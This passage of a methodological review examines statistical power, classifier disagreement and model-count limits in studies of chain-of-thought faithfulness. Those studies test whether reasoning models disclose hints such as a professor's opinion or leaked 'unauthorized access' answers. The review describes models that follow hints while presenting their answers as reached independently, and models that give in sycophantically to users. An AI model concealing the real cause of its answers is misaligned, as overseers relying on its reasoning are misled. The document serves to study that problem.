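Power depends strongly on how often the two models agree. In one example, the models give the same outcome on 90% of 500 questions, and the new one is truly 2 points more accurate. Power is about 25%, and a significant result exaggerates the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. Five hundred questions would also be enough if the models agreed on 97.5% of them, because the questions on which they differ would add less noise.

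The models and most of the tests behind the GLUE results are now obsolete, but similar problems appear in recent work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of a 1% rate of harmful responses. Power ranged from 14.9%, for a suite of 250 prompts, to 59.3%, for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model in a test for a reduction only, or 4,670 in a test for a change in either direction. The formula for two rates also gives 4,670.

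*JudgeSense* (2026) measured how rewording a prompt affects judge models, which grade other models' work. In 36 of the 87 judge-task combinations with usable data, the smallest detectable effect was larger than the reported effect. The paper therefore bases its main claims on pooled results. Pooling increases power, but an average effect across many judges may not hold for a given judge.

These studies do not measure how common low power is in faithfulness research, but the same arithmetic applies there. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* notes that language researchers rarely plan sample sizes and usually take the number of questions from an existing dataset. This is riskier in hint tests because researchers may not know how many responses will count until they run the test.

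### Large differences need few cases

A common defence of small samples is that the important effects are large, which is true for some findings. For example, the formula requires only 11 cases per model to detect the 50-point gap between Young's highest and lowest faithfulness rates.

Another of Young's results could have been detected with even fewer responses. Using a keyword search, Young found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in 0.0% of its final answers. Ten responses would almost certainly have revealed a gap this wide. A larger sample could not show whether keywords are a good measure of acknowledgement, and Young describes the measure as approximate.

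A small sample is harder to defend for finer claims, such as the order of models with similar rates or the effect of a modest change in training. Researchers also rarely know in advance that a difference is large. If they run a small study and then cite a large observed difference as proof that the sample was big enough, they may be relying on an exaggerated estimate. A confidence interval is a better guide. If even its lower end is a large difference, the sample was big enough for the claim.

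Detecting a difference takes less data than estimating its size precisely. If one model is faithful in 18 of 20 cases and another in 8 of 20, the observed difference is 50 percentage points and clearly significant. But the 95% Newcombe confidence interval runs from about 20 to 69 points, so the true difference could be moderate or very large.

Published figures for the smallest detectable difference can also be too small. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that operate computers leak private information, gives a figure of 11.7 points for 117 cases. That figure is right for comparing an estimated rate with one that is known exactly. If both rates are estimates from 117 cases each, the smallest detectable difference is about 16 points. The study's largest differences are several times that size, so the correction matters little for them.

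### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a difference that matters. In Pan and Pan's run of 200 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a selection gap of 2.4 points, with an interval of −2.6 to 7.2. A run of that precision could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more, so its result does not show that a correctness filter is harmless for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or that the filter matters less for that model than for GLM-5.3.

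*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) provides an example from research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Six models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and a simulated user then disputed each verdict. Reasoning models abandoned a correct answer in 17.3% of trials and other models in 21.5%, a difference Jittham reports as non-significant (p = 0.156). With 600 trials in each group, the basic formula gives a p-value nearer 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.3 to 8.7 percentage points, so reasoning models could be about as prone to abandoning correct answers as the others, or much less so.

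The study also describes the two groups' drift toward calling reviews genuine as nearly identical, at 11.3 and 11.0 points. If all the judgments are independent, the margin of error for the difference between those figures is about 7 points. The data therefore do not establish that the true values are close.

Card and colleagues advise against the practice, found in some papers, of interpreting a finished study by calculating its power from the observed difference. That difference is noisy, and the calculation only restates the p-value. For the GLM-5.3 pilot, the power of 0.39 adds no evidence beyond the p-value of 0.09 about whether the gap was real. The 0.39 is useful for planning a new run on the assumption that the true gap is 8.8 points.

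After data collection, the confidence interval shows which differences remain plausible more directly than the smallest detectable difference does. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests ways to help AI agents notice when a tool has failed without an error message. In one control experiment, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without an extra warning. The paper lists a smallest detectable difference of 17 points for this control and cautions that such null results are not evidence of equivalence. The confidence interval for the difference is much narrower, at −5.3 to 5.3 points, because the agents attempted the same tasks in both conditions. The control therefore gives reasonable evidence against a 10-point effect but not against a 4-point one.

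*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories change meaning between models, found a non-significant effect about a quarter the size of the smallest effect it could detect. The paper says this result fits an effect too small to detect at least as well as it fits no effect, and estimates that distinguishing the two would require 10 to 15 times the sample.

To show that two rates are practically the same, a study needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within a small margin set in advance. The audit plan in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to claims that compressing a model causes no loss of accuracy. The test uses the study's own margin, or 2 points if the study states none. If the study has too few questions for this test, the auditors label the claim "underpowered for its own assertion" rather than false,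 since the accuracy may be unchanged.

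## How the choice of classifier changes the score

When Young had three classifiers label the same 10,276 influenced cases, their overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, far more than the sampling error of less than one point.

### Three classifiers on the same cases

The simplest classifier searches each chain of thought for 38 text patterns, such as "previous conversation" or "Stanford professor", and labels the response faithful if it finds one. The second, the pipeline, runs the same search, then sends responses without a match to a panel of three language models, which decides by majority vote. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that judges every case alone and produced the 69.7% rate. The panel and Sonnet 4 had the same instructions, which Young prints in full. Under these instructions, a response counts as faithful only if the hint was "load-bearing",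 meaning that the reasoning depends on it to reach the answer.

The table gives the rates for each hint, and its last two columns compare the pipeline with Sonnet 4. The metadata hint is an answer key hidden in a tag attached to the question.

| Hint | Cases | Text patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
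| Consistency | 650 | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| All | 10,276 | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 0.28 |

The 95% interval is 81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet 4. More cases would narrow both intervals but not close the gap between them.

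The classifier also changes which hints models appear to acknowledge most often. Under Sonnet 4's labels, models acknowledge the consistency hint least often and the professor's opinion second least. Under the pipeline's labels, they acknowledge the professor's opinion most often and the metadata hint least often. Young's finding that social pressure produces the least faithful reasoning therefore holds only under Sonnet 4's labels.

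The overall text-pattern rate of 74.4% is doubtful. It matches the rates that Young gives for the 12 models, but the five text-pattern rates, weighted by the number of cases, average 81.9%, so one set of figures must be wrong. The panel added less than one percentage point to the pattern search if the overall rate is 81.9%, and eight points if it is 74.4%. The counts for the pipeline and Sonnet 4 don't have this conflict.

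### Agreement and disagreement

Two classifiers that label most responses faithful will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the grader hint, the pipeline labelled 80.6% of cases faithful and Sonnet 4 labelled 77.7% faithful. If their labels were unrelated, both would label 62.6% of cases faithful and 4.3% unfaithful, for a chance agreement of about 67%. They actually agreed on 80.8%, so kappa is (0.808 − 0.670) ÷ 0.330, or 0.42. Raw agreement is slightly higher for the unauthorized-access hint, but kappa is lower because both classifiers label more of those responses faithful, which raises chance agreement.

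Kappa can be low even when two classifiers disagree in a consistent direction. For the professor's opinion, the pipeline's rate (97.3%) is so far from Sonnet 4's (53.9%) that kappa could not have exceeded 0.064, and the observed value is 0.060. The pipeline classified as positive nearly every response that Sonnet 4 did.

McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of disagreement, rules out chance as the reason for this difference in rates. For the professor's opinion, 883 responses were faithful by the pipeline alone and 2 by Sonnet 4 alone. If the classifiers had equal underlying rates, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, with about 442 falling on each side. The statistic that Young reports is the square of the z-score used earlier for the grader hint:

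(883 − 2)² ÷ (883 + 2) = 877,

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Even with the strongest possible clustering, where all 12 models have the same pair of labels on every question, dividing the statistic by 12 would leave 73.

The test shows that the classifiers have different rates, but it doesn't show which one is right. It can also make two classifiers look more alike than they are, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. For the grader hint, the rates are only 2.9 points apart, but the classifiers labeled 19% of the responses differently.

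### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young attributes the gap to the classifiers measuring different things. In a common case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the question and says it also arrives at B. The text patterns match the mention, so the pipeline labels the response faithful. Sonnet 4 labels it unfaithful because the reasoning presents the professor's opinion as incidental.

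This explanation fits the professor's opinion hint well, since the text patterns account for almost all of the pipeline's faithful labels there. It does not fit the 722 responses, across all hints, that only Sonnet 4 labelled faithful. These are about a quarter of all the disagreements. The pipeline labels a response unfaithful only after its panel has voted, and the panel had the same definition as Sonnet 4, so these disagreements come from judges applying the same definition differently.

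Young also gave the judges different amounts of text, cutting each chain of thought to 4,000 characters for the panel and to 8,000 for Sonnet 4, which received the beginning and the end. OLMo-3-7B's median chain of thought has 3,818 tokens, or roughly 15,000 characters, so both limits would remove much of it. Sonnet 4 could therefore receive an acknowledgement near the end that was cut from the panel's text, and an acknowledgement in the middle could be cut from both.

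The classifiers also disagree about what counts as a reference to a hint. One model chose D as the answer "most consistent with the expected format". Sonnet 4 classified this as a reference to the metadata hint, but the pipeline did not. Of the 722 responses, 297 came from prompts with the metadata hint.

The better definition depends on the use. A mention may be enough for an overseer who wants to know that the model saw a professor's opinion and might have followed it, but it does not show that the reasoning reports the cause of the answer. If the hint changed the answer, reasoning that mentions the hint but presents the answer as reached independently is false.

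### Correcting for classifier errors

When a classifier aims at the right thing but makes mistakes, researchers can correct its rate if they know how often it errs. Sensitivity is the share of truly faithful responses that it labels faithful, and specificity is the share of truly unfaithful responses that it labels unfaithful. The observed rate is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

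Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for the true rate, using a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a true rate of 50% appears as 55%, and a true rate of 90% appears as 83%. At a true rate of 67%, false positives and false negatives cancel out, so the measured rate is correct even though some individual classifications are wrong.

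The classifier's errors shrink the differences between models, whatever their true rates. An observed difference is the true one multiplied by the denominator, known as Youden's J, which here is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.7. An observed gap of 20 points therefore implies a true gap of about 29. Smaller observed gaps take more data to detect. With perfect labels, distinguishing true rates of 50% and 70% takes about 91 counted responses per model. This classifier would turn those rates into 55% and 69%, which take about 185 responses per model to distinguish. In general, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/J², which is about two here.

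The corrected rate has a wider interval, because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample. Suppose that they check the classifier on 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful responses and get the 90% and 80% above. If it then labels 69% of new responses faithful, the corrected rate is 70%. The formula from Lee and colleagues gives these margins:

| New responses | 95% margin, uncorrected | 95% margin, corrected |
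|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points | ±7.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±6.9 points |

Nine thousand more responses barely help, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 used to check the classifier.

Raw judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In simulations, Arawjo found that significance tests on the raw scores of such judges produced too many false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the problem was worst at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the false positives but did not eliminate them.

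Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random subset with human labels and subtracts it from the result for the full sample. The gain in precision can be modest. If the judge's scores explain 40% of the variance in human scores, adding a large set of judge labels improves precision about as much as collecting 50% more human labels.

### The need for a reference standard

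All of these corrections need responses whose true labels are known. Young has no human labels, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity or specificity of the three classifiers on those cases. Agreement between classifiers can't replace human labels, because two classifiers may make the same mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which uses OpenAI's o3 to judge faithfulness, reports kappas of 0.752 and 0.649 between judges on 16 outputs. With so few outputs, one changed label could move kappa by about 0.1. The paper also reports a small manual check and describes its agreement with the judges as fair.

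Human labels are a better standard for some questions than for others. Annotators can tell whether a chain of thought mentions a professor, but not whether the professor's opinion caused the answer. If they accept reasoning because it sounds plausible, a correction based on their labels will bring the classifier closer to their judgment, but not necessarily to the truth.

The correction also assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on new responses as on the responses used to check it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items were similar. GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in the calibration set, and the study explicitly assumed that those rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

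Comparisons between small and large models are especially likely to mislead if the classifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose both models have a true faithfulness rate of 70%, and the classifier's specificity is 80% for both. Its sensitivity is 90% for the large model but only 80% for the small one, perhaps because the small model's acknowledgements are harder to recognize. The observed rates are then 69% and 62%. If researchers measured the error rates only on the large model and applied them to both, the corrected rates would be 70% and 60%, which widens a false gap from 7 points to 10.

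Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure in real data. Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, and the true labels were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
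|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave the wrong model a large and statistically significant lead. Separate corrections avoided that error, but their interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler advises reporting each model's J, with its interval, before using a shared correction. This check can still miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not significant and the models were nearly tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

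A similar problem is likely in faithfulness studies, because judges do worse on wrong answers and small models usually give more of them. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the human-labelled responses from FaithCoT-Bench for unfaithfulness. A randomly chosen unfaithful response outscored a randomly chosen faithful one 83% of the time among correct answers and 68% of the time among wrong answers, where chance is 50%. The 15-point difference has a 95% interval of 9 to 21 points. Part of it reflects the mix of models and subjects, but most of it remained in comparisons within subjects.

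### Tests of model judges

Two other studies from 2026 measured how well language models judge reasoning. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A model then rewrote one step in each so that it no longer followed from the previous one. Three judges saw either the altered step with the text before it, or the whole altered solution. They also saw the original versions, which were used to measure their false-alarm rate. J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

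| Judge | Single step: detected | Single step: false alarms | J | Whole solution: detected | Whole solution: false alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 0.71 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 0.65 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 0.39 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 0.82 | 94.2% | 40.4% | 0.54 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most altered steps but was the least accurate judge of single steps overall, because it also rejected nearly 30% of the sound ones. All three judges did much worse on whole solutions, which is how most faithfulness studies present reasoning. At GPT-4.1's J of 0.34, the measured difference would be about a third of the true one, and detecting it would take roughly eight times the sample.

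The judges were also poor at detecting missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still gave an average completeness score of about 3 out of 4. These tests measure whether reasoning is logical and complete, not whether it reflects what produced the answer. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the same task as Young's classifiers, deciding whether a model's reasoning disclosed a hint's influence. The test used 1,016 responses from BonaFide, a benchmark in which ten models followed misleading hints and 87.5% of the responses did not disclose the hint. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 58.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing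 would score 50%. These figures imply a J of 0.16 for Qwen and −0.15 for Llama. Correcting Qwen's scores would multiply every observed difference, and the error in that difference, by about six. Because Llama's J is negative, the more faithful of two models would tend to get the lower score.

Both studies used small judges, and neither tested Claude Sonnet 4 or Young's panel. But the results show that a model can return a yes-or-no verdict as instructed and still provide almost no information about disclosure.

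### DeepSeek-R1 at 39% and at 74.8%

Chance explains little of the gap between the 39% that Yanda Chen's team reported for DeepSeek-R1 and the 74.8% that Young found in more than a thousand cases. But the studies differed in at least three ways, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

Young and Chen's team worded their hints differently. Young's version of the professor's opinion adds references to the professor's expertise and a "well-established answer". Young's grader hint is in plain English, while Chen's team used a Python snippet, and Young's unauthorized-access hint includes an instruction to use the leaked answer.

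Young also used a different model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which came out on 28 May 2025, after Chen's team had published its results.

Both studies used a version of Claude Sonnet as the judge, but with different prompts, and Young describes the newer definition of acknowledgement as broader. The choice of classifier alone can change this model's rate a lot. On the same 1,193 responses, the text patterns gave 91.6% and the pipeline gave 94.8%.

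The score also depends on how the cases are averaged. Young's 74.8% gives every influenced case equal weight, so hints that change answers more often count for more. Weighting the five hints equally would lower the rate to 66.6%.

The two figures therefore don't show that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful, or that either study made a mistake. To separate the three main causes, a study would need to test both versions of the model on both sets of hints and label every response with both classifiers, which would give eight rates instead of two.

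### Rankings under one fixed classifier

A common reply is that comparisons between models are still informative if the same classifier labels them all, even if absolute rates depend on the classifier. Young's *Lie to Me* takes this view and describes the rankings as stable across classifiers. The correction formula supports it if sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and J is positive, because differences between models then shrink but their order stays the same.

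If both classifiers met that condition for the same kind of faithfulness, they would rank the models in the same order, apart from chance differences. Young reports that the rankings differ. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth under the pipeline and third under Sonnet 4.

Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order when the classifier is Sonnet 4 instead of the pipeline. In 11 of those 15, the difference is significant by the basic formula under both classifiers, so each classifier would have supported a confident claim that contradicted the other's. Seven of the 11 also pass the Bonferroni threshold for 66 comparisons under both classifiers, though fewer would after an adjustment for clustering.

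The other 51 pairs keep their order, including some that matter in practice. The table shows the first model's lead in percentage points, which is negative when it is behind.

| Models compared | Text patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Seed-1.6-Flash | 67.9 | 60.5 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and QwQ-32B | 42.4 | 32.4 | 12.0 |
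| Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 31.0 | 27.0 | −12.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B and OLMo-3-7B | −4.4 | −8.3 | 24.1 |

All three classifiers rate the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models as more faithful than the older ones, but by different amounts. For the OLMo models, which come from one family and differ mainly in size, the ranking itself depends on the classifier. Sonnet 4 rates the larger model as far more faithful, while the pipeline rates the smaller one as more faithful, so the conclusion of a study that used only one of them would depend on which it chose.

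Results from a fixed classifier can still support a narrower claim about what it measures. For example, Qwen3.5-27B may well mention hints more often than OLMo-3.1-32B but present them as reasons for its answer less often. These two statements contradict each other only if both behaviors are called faithfulness.

Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range of their rates. This is cheap, since Sonnet 4 labelled the whole dataset for $48.99. The true rate could still lie outside that range if both classifiers err in the same direction, so the range is not a confidence interval. Human labels for a random sample of each model's responses would help to detect such shared errors and would show whether a classifier's error rates differ between small and large models.

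## How many models a general claim needs

Faithfulness studies often draw general conclusions about models, such as that larger models are more faithful or that one training method produces more faithful reasoning. The sample size for such a claim is the number of models tested, because each model has only one size, one training history and one developer. Young's study has 10,276 influenced cases from 12 models, so it provides 12 observations of how faithfulness varies with any of these properties.

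If all 12 models count equally, their mean faithfulness rate is 68.7%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a model from the mean) of 14.1 points. If the models are a random sample of all open-weight reasoning models, the standard error is 14.1 / √12, or 4.1 points, and the 95% interval is about 60% to 78%, a margin of 9.0 points. The much narrower margin of 0.9 points applies only to these 12 models. Unlimited questions would reduce the wider margin only to about 8.9 points, because almost all of the spread comes from real differences between models.

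### Intervals for correlations

Claims about size usually rest on a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. The chance error of r is lopsided when r is far from zero, so the usual interval, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts r to another scale:

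w = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3),

where n is the number of models. The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below w to 1.96 above it, and r = (e^(2w) − 1) / (e^(2w) + 1) converts both limits back. As with two rates, 80% power requires a true value 2.80 standard errors from zero, so the smallest detectable correlation is the r that corresponds to w = 2.80 / √(n − 3).

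| Independent models | A study with this many models | Smallest detectable correlation | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Jittham | 0.92 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 12 | Young | 0.73 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 18 | Mayne and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
| 75 | Siegel and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.31 to 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an R² of 0.54. A study of 12 models can therefore reliably detect an effect of model size only if size explains more than half the variation between models.

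Jittham tested whether models that already call nearly every hotel review genuine give in less often when a user disputes their verdict, since they have little room to move further in that direction. Across six models the correlation was −0.16, with an interval of roughly −0.86 to 0.75. Jittham calls the result inconclusive and calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.50 would take about 29 models. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 models for future work, but a sample of that size would reliably detect only correlations above about 0.6.

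The same uncertainty affects comparisons of classifiers. In the companion paper, Young ranks the 12 models once with the pipeline and once with Claude Sonnet 4, and reports a correlation of 0.67 between the two rankings, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.90. In a larger population of models, the two rankings might therefore be almost the same or only weakly related.

### Model size in Young's study

Young found no strong linear relationship between faithfulness and the logarithm of active parameters (R² = 0.07, a correlation of either 0.26 or −0.26). If the correlation is positive, its 95% confidence interval with 12 models runs from about −0.36 to 0.73, so a substantial trend is still possible.

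The regression probably had only 11 models, because ByteDance has not disclosed the size of Seed-1.6-Flash. The published sizes and rates of the other 11 give a correlation of 0.27, with an interval of −0.39 to 0.75. This correlation also rounds to an R² of 0.07 and confirms that the slope is positive. Faithfulness rises by 2.4 points per doubling of active parameters, with an interval of −4.0 to 8.8. Over the full range of model sizes, from 3 billion to 37 billion active parameters, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 32.

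The correlation also depends on whether size is measured by active or total parameters. With total parameters, the correlation for the same 11 models is 0.74, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.93, and it is 0.70 with the pipeline's labels. Much of the change comes from GPT-OSS-120B, the second most faithful model, which has the second-smallest active count but a fairly large total. Young's data therefore cannot support a claim that size hardly matters. The higher correlation does not prove that size improves faithfulness either, because the models with the most total parameters are mostly recent flagships, which differ from the small models in many ways besides size.

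Young's abstract goes further and states that training method and model family predict faithfulness more strongly than parameter count. Family accounts for 78% of the variation between the 12 models, but this is no evidence of a family effect, because family would still account for 73% on average (8/11) if the models were assigned at random to families of the same sizes. The chance figure is this high because the models come from nine families, six of which have only one model, and a single model always matches its family average exactly.

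The training labels do not separate the more faithful models from the less faithful ones either. Young lists six models as trained with reinforcement learning (RL) alone, which rewards a model for good outputs, such as correct answers. These six include both the most faithful model, at 89.9%, and the least faithful, at 39.7%. OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B are the same size but differ in faithfulness, so something other than size must affect it, though size may also matter.

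### Reinforcement learning as a predictor

Basu and Chakraborty make a similar claim in their March 2026 study of reasoning rigidity, their term for answers that stay the same when someone changes the reasoning. They call RL-based reasoning training the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample of 16 models, three of which they label as RL-trained: OpenAI's o4-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. They define "necessity" as the share of sentence deletions that change the answer.

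The main support comes from comparisons between models of one developer:

| Developer | Comparison model: sentiment, mathematics | Reasoning model: sentiment, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 0.1%, 8.8% | o4-mini: 88.3%, 87.5% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 10.8%, 3.6% | R1-32B: 39.8%, 91.3% |
| xAI | Grok-4 non-reasoning: 7.2%, 6.5% | Grok-4 reasoning: 1.4%, 15.7% |

The gaps at OpenAI and DeepSeek are far too large to be sampling error, but they are hard to attribute to RL because the models in each pair also differ in other ways. V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, while R1-32B is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained, without RL, to imitate R1's outputs. R1-32B is therefore at best indirect evidence about RL, as is the study's other R1 model, which is based on Llama.

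The xAI pair does not support the claim, whether or not its reasoning mode was trained with RL. If it was, the mode's 1.4% on sentiment is a counterexample, and if it was not, the pair contains no RL-trained model. xAI has not disclosed how it trained the mode. Basu and Chakraborty classified it as not RL-trained because of how it behaved in their tests, so that label cannot help test whether RL training predicts the behavior. They also count xAI in the abstract as one of three developers that confirm the claim, but in the discussion they describe the claim as "contradicted by Grok and Gemini".

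That leaves two pairs. If each pair were equally likely to favour either model, both would agree with the hypothesis a quarter of the time. Bringing that probability below 5% would take at least five pairs, all agreeing with the hypothesis.

The strength of a comparison across all the models depends on how Grok-4 reasoning is labelled. On sentiment, where 15 models have results, the three labelled RL-trained rank first, second and fourth. If the labels were assigned at random, the RL group would rank at least that high only 0.4% of the time. Moving Grok-4 reasoning, which ranks twelfth, into the RL group raises that probability to about 5%.

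Other labels are also doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty treat GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 as general-purpose models, but Young lists both as trained with RL. The two models' necessity scores on sentiment are 0.3% and 37.1%, at opposite ends of the range for the general-purpose group. Basu and Chakraborty class Nemotron-Ultra and Gemini 2.5 Pro as not RL-trained. On mathematics, Nemotron-Ultra scores 88.7%, slightly above o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 53.7%. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their claim needs a broader test. Testing more models with documented training would help with these problems, but adding more questions per model would not.

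Its claims about safety are based on even fewer models. Basu and Chakraborty combine faithfulness and resistance to a user's wrong answer into one score. Across 11 models, this score has a correlation of 0.66 (p = 0.026) with the ability to spot a planted arithmetic error, and faithfulness alone has a correlation of 0.44 (p = 0.14). The confidence intervals are about 0.10 to 0.90 and −0.22 to 0.82, so the data do not establish that either score predicts better than the other, although Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the combined score does. They also report that more faithful models give in to users more often, which they call a paradox, but the confidence interval for that correlation (0.53) includes zero.

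### Models from one family

All these intervals assume that the models are independent, which is unlikely within a family because its models share architecture and training. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of AI agents that write code for games, covers 13 models from four families and finds that 79% of the variance in ability lies between families. Randomly reassigning the family labels reduces the share to 25%, so the similarity within families is real. The share in Young's data is 78%, but that is barely above the chance level. The *OpenGameEval* result concerns coding ability, and faithfulness may vary differently within families.

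Similar models carry less information than their number suggests. If n models come from families of m models each, and the correlation within families is ρ, they are worth about

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

independent models for a claim about something that all the models in a family share, such as the developer's training methods. The 75 models tested by Siegel and colleagues come from 13 families, or 5.8 per family on average. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 22 independent models, and the smallest detectable correlation would rise from 0.32 to 0.56.

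A multilevel model takes the dependence into account directly. For a claim about size, it could have the form

faithfulness rate = a + family effect + b × log₂(size) + model effect.

The family effect accounts for what a developer's models have in common, and b is the change in faithfulness for each doubling in size. *OpenGameEval* uses a family level of this kind for ability. The method needs enough families to estimate how much families vary, and enough variation in size within them to estimate b. Young's data have neither, since only three families have two models and only one of those pairs, OLMo, differs much in size. Comparisons within families would put b at about 10 points per doubling with Sonnet 4's labels and −5 with the pipeline's, based almost entirely on OLMo.

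A simpler check is to leave out one family at a time and repeat the analysis. Applied to the 11 models of known size in Young's study, with Sonnet 4's labels, it gives these correlations between faithfulness and size:

| Family left out | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| AI2 (OLMo) | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.55 | 0.76 |
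| Any one of the other four | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.71 to 0.75 |

Leaving out one developer's models can make the correlation with active parameters nearly vanish or double. The correlation with total parameters does not depend on any single family, but it could still reflect something that large models from several developers share, such as more extensive training. This check cannot detect that.

### Several sizes from one developer

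Dependence between models in the same family makes claims about developers harder to support, but it can help with claims about size. Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes many of the differences that obscure a trend in a mixed collection. For example, Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with every step in size across six Qwen 3 models, but found no clear trend among proprietary models from different developers.

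The gain in precision can be large. In Young's data, rates typically lie about 11 points from the trend line for active parameters, and the smallest detectable slope is roughly 9 points per doubling. A study could instead use six models from one family, roughly half as many as Young, spaced evenly from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If their rates typically lay 5 points from the line, the smallest detectable slope would be about 4 points per doubling.

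Several results from the same model are weaker evidence for a general claim than the same number of results from different models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit a text just enough to change their own verdict on it, and counted an edit as faithful if the verdict changed. They report a correlation of 0.87 between model size and faithfulness across 60 results, which come from testing each model on two datasets with three prompts. Fisher's formula with n = 60 would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.92, but this treats the 60 results as independent even though they come from only ten models.

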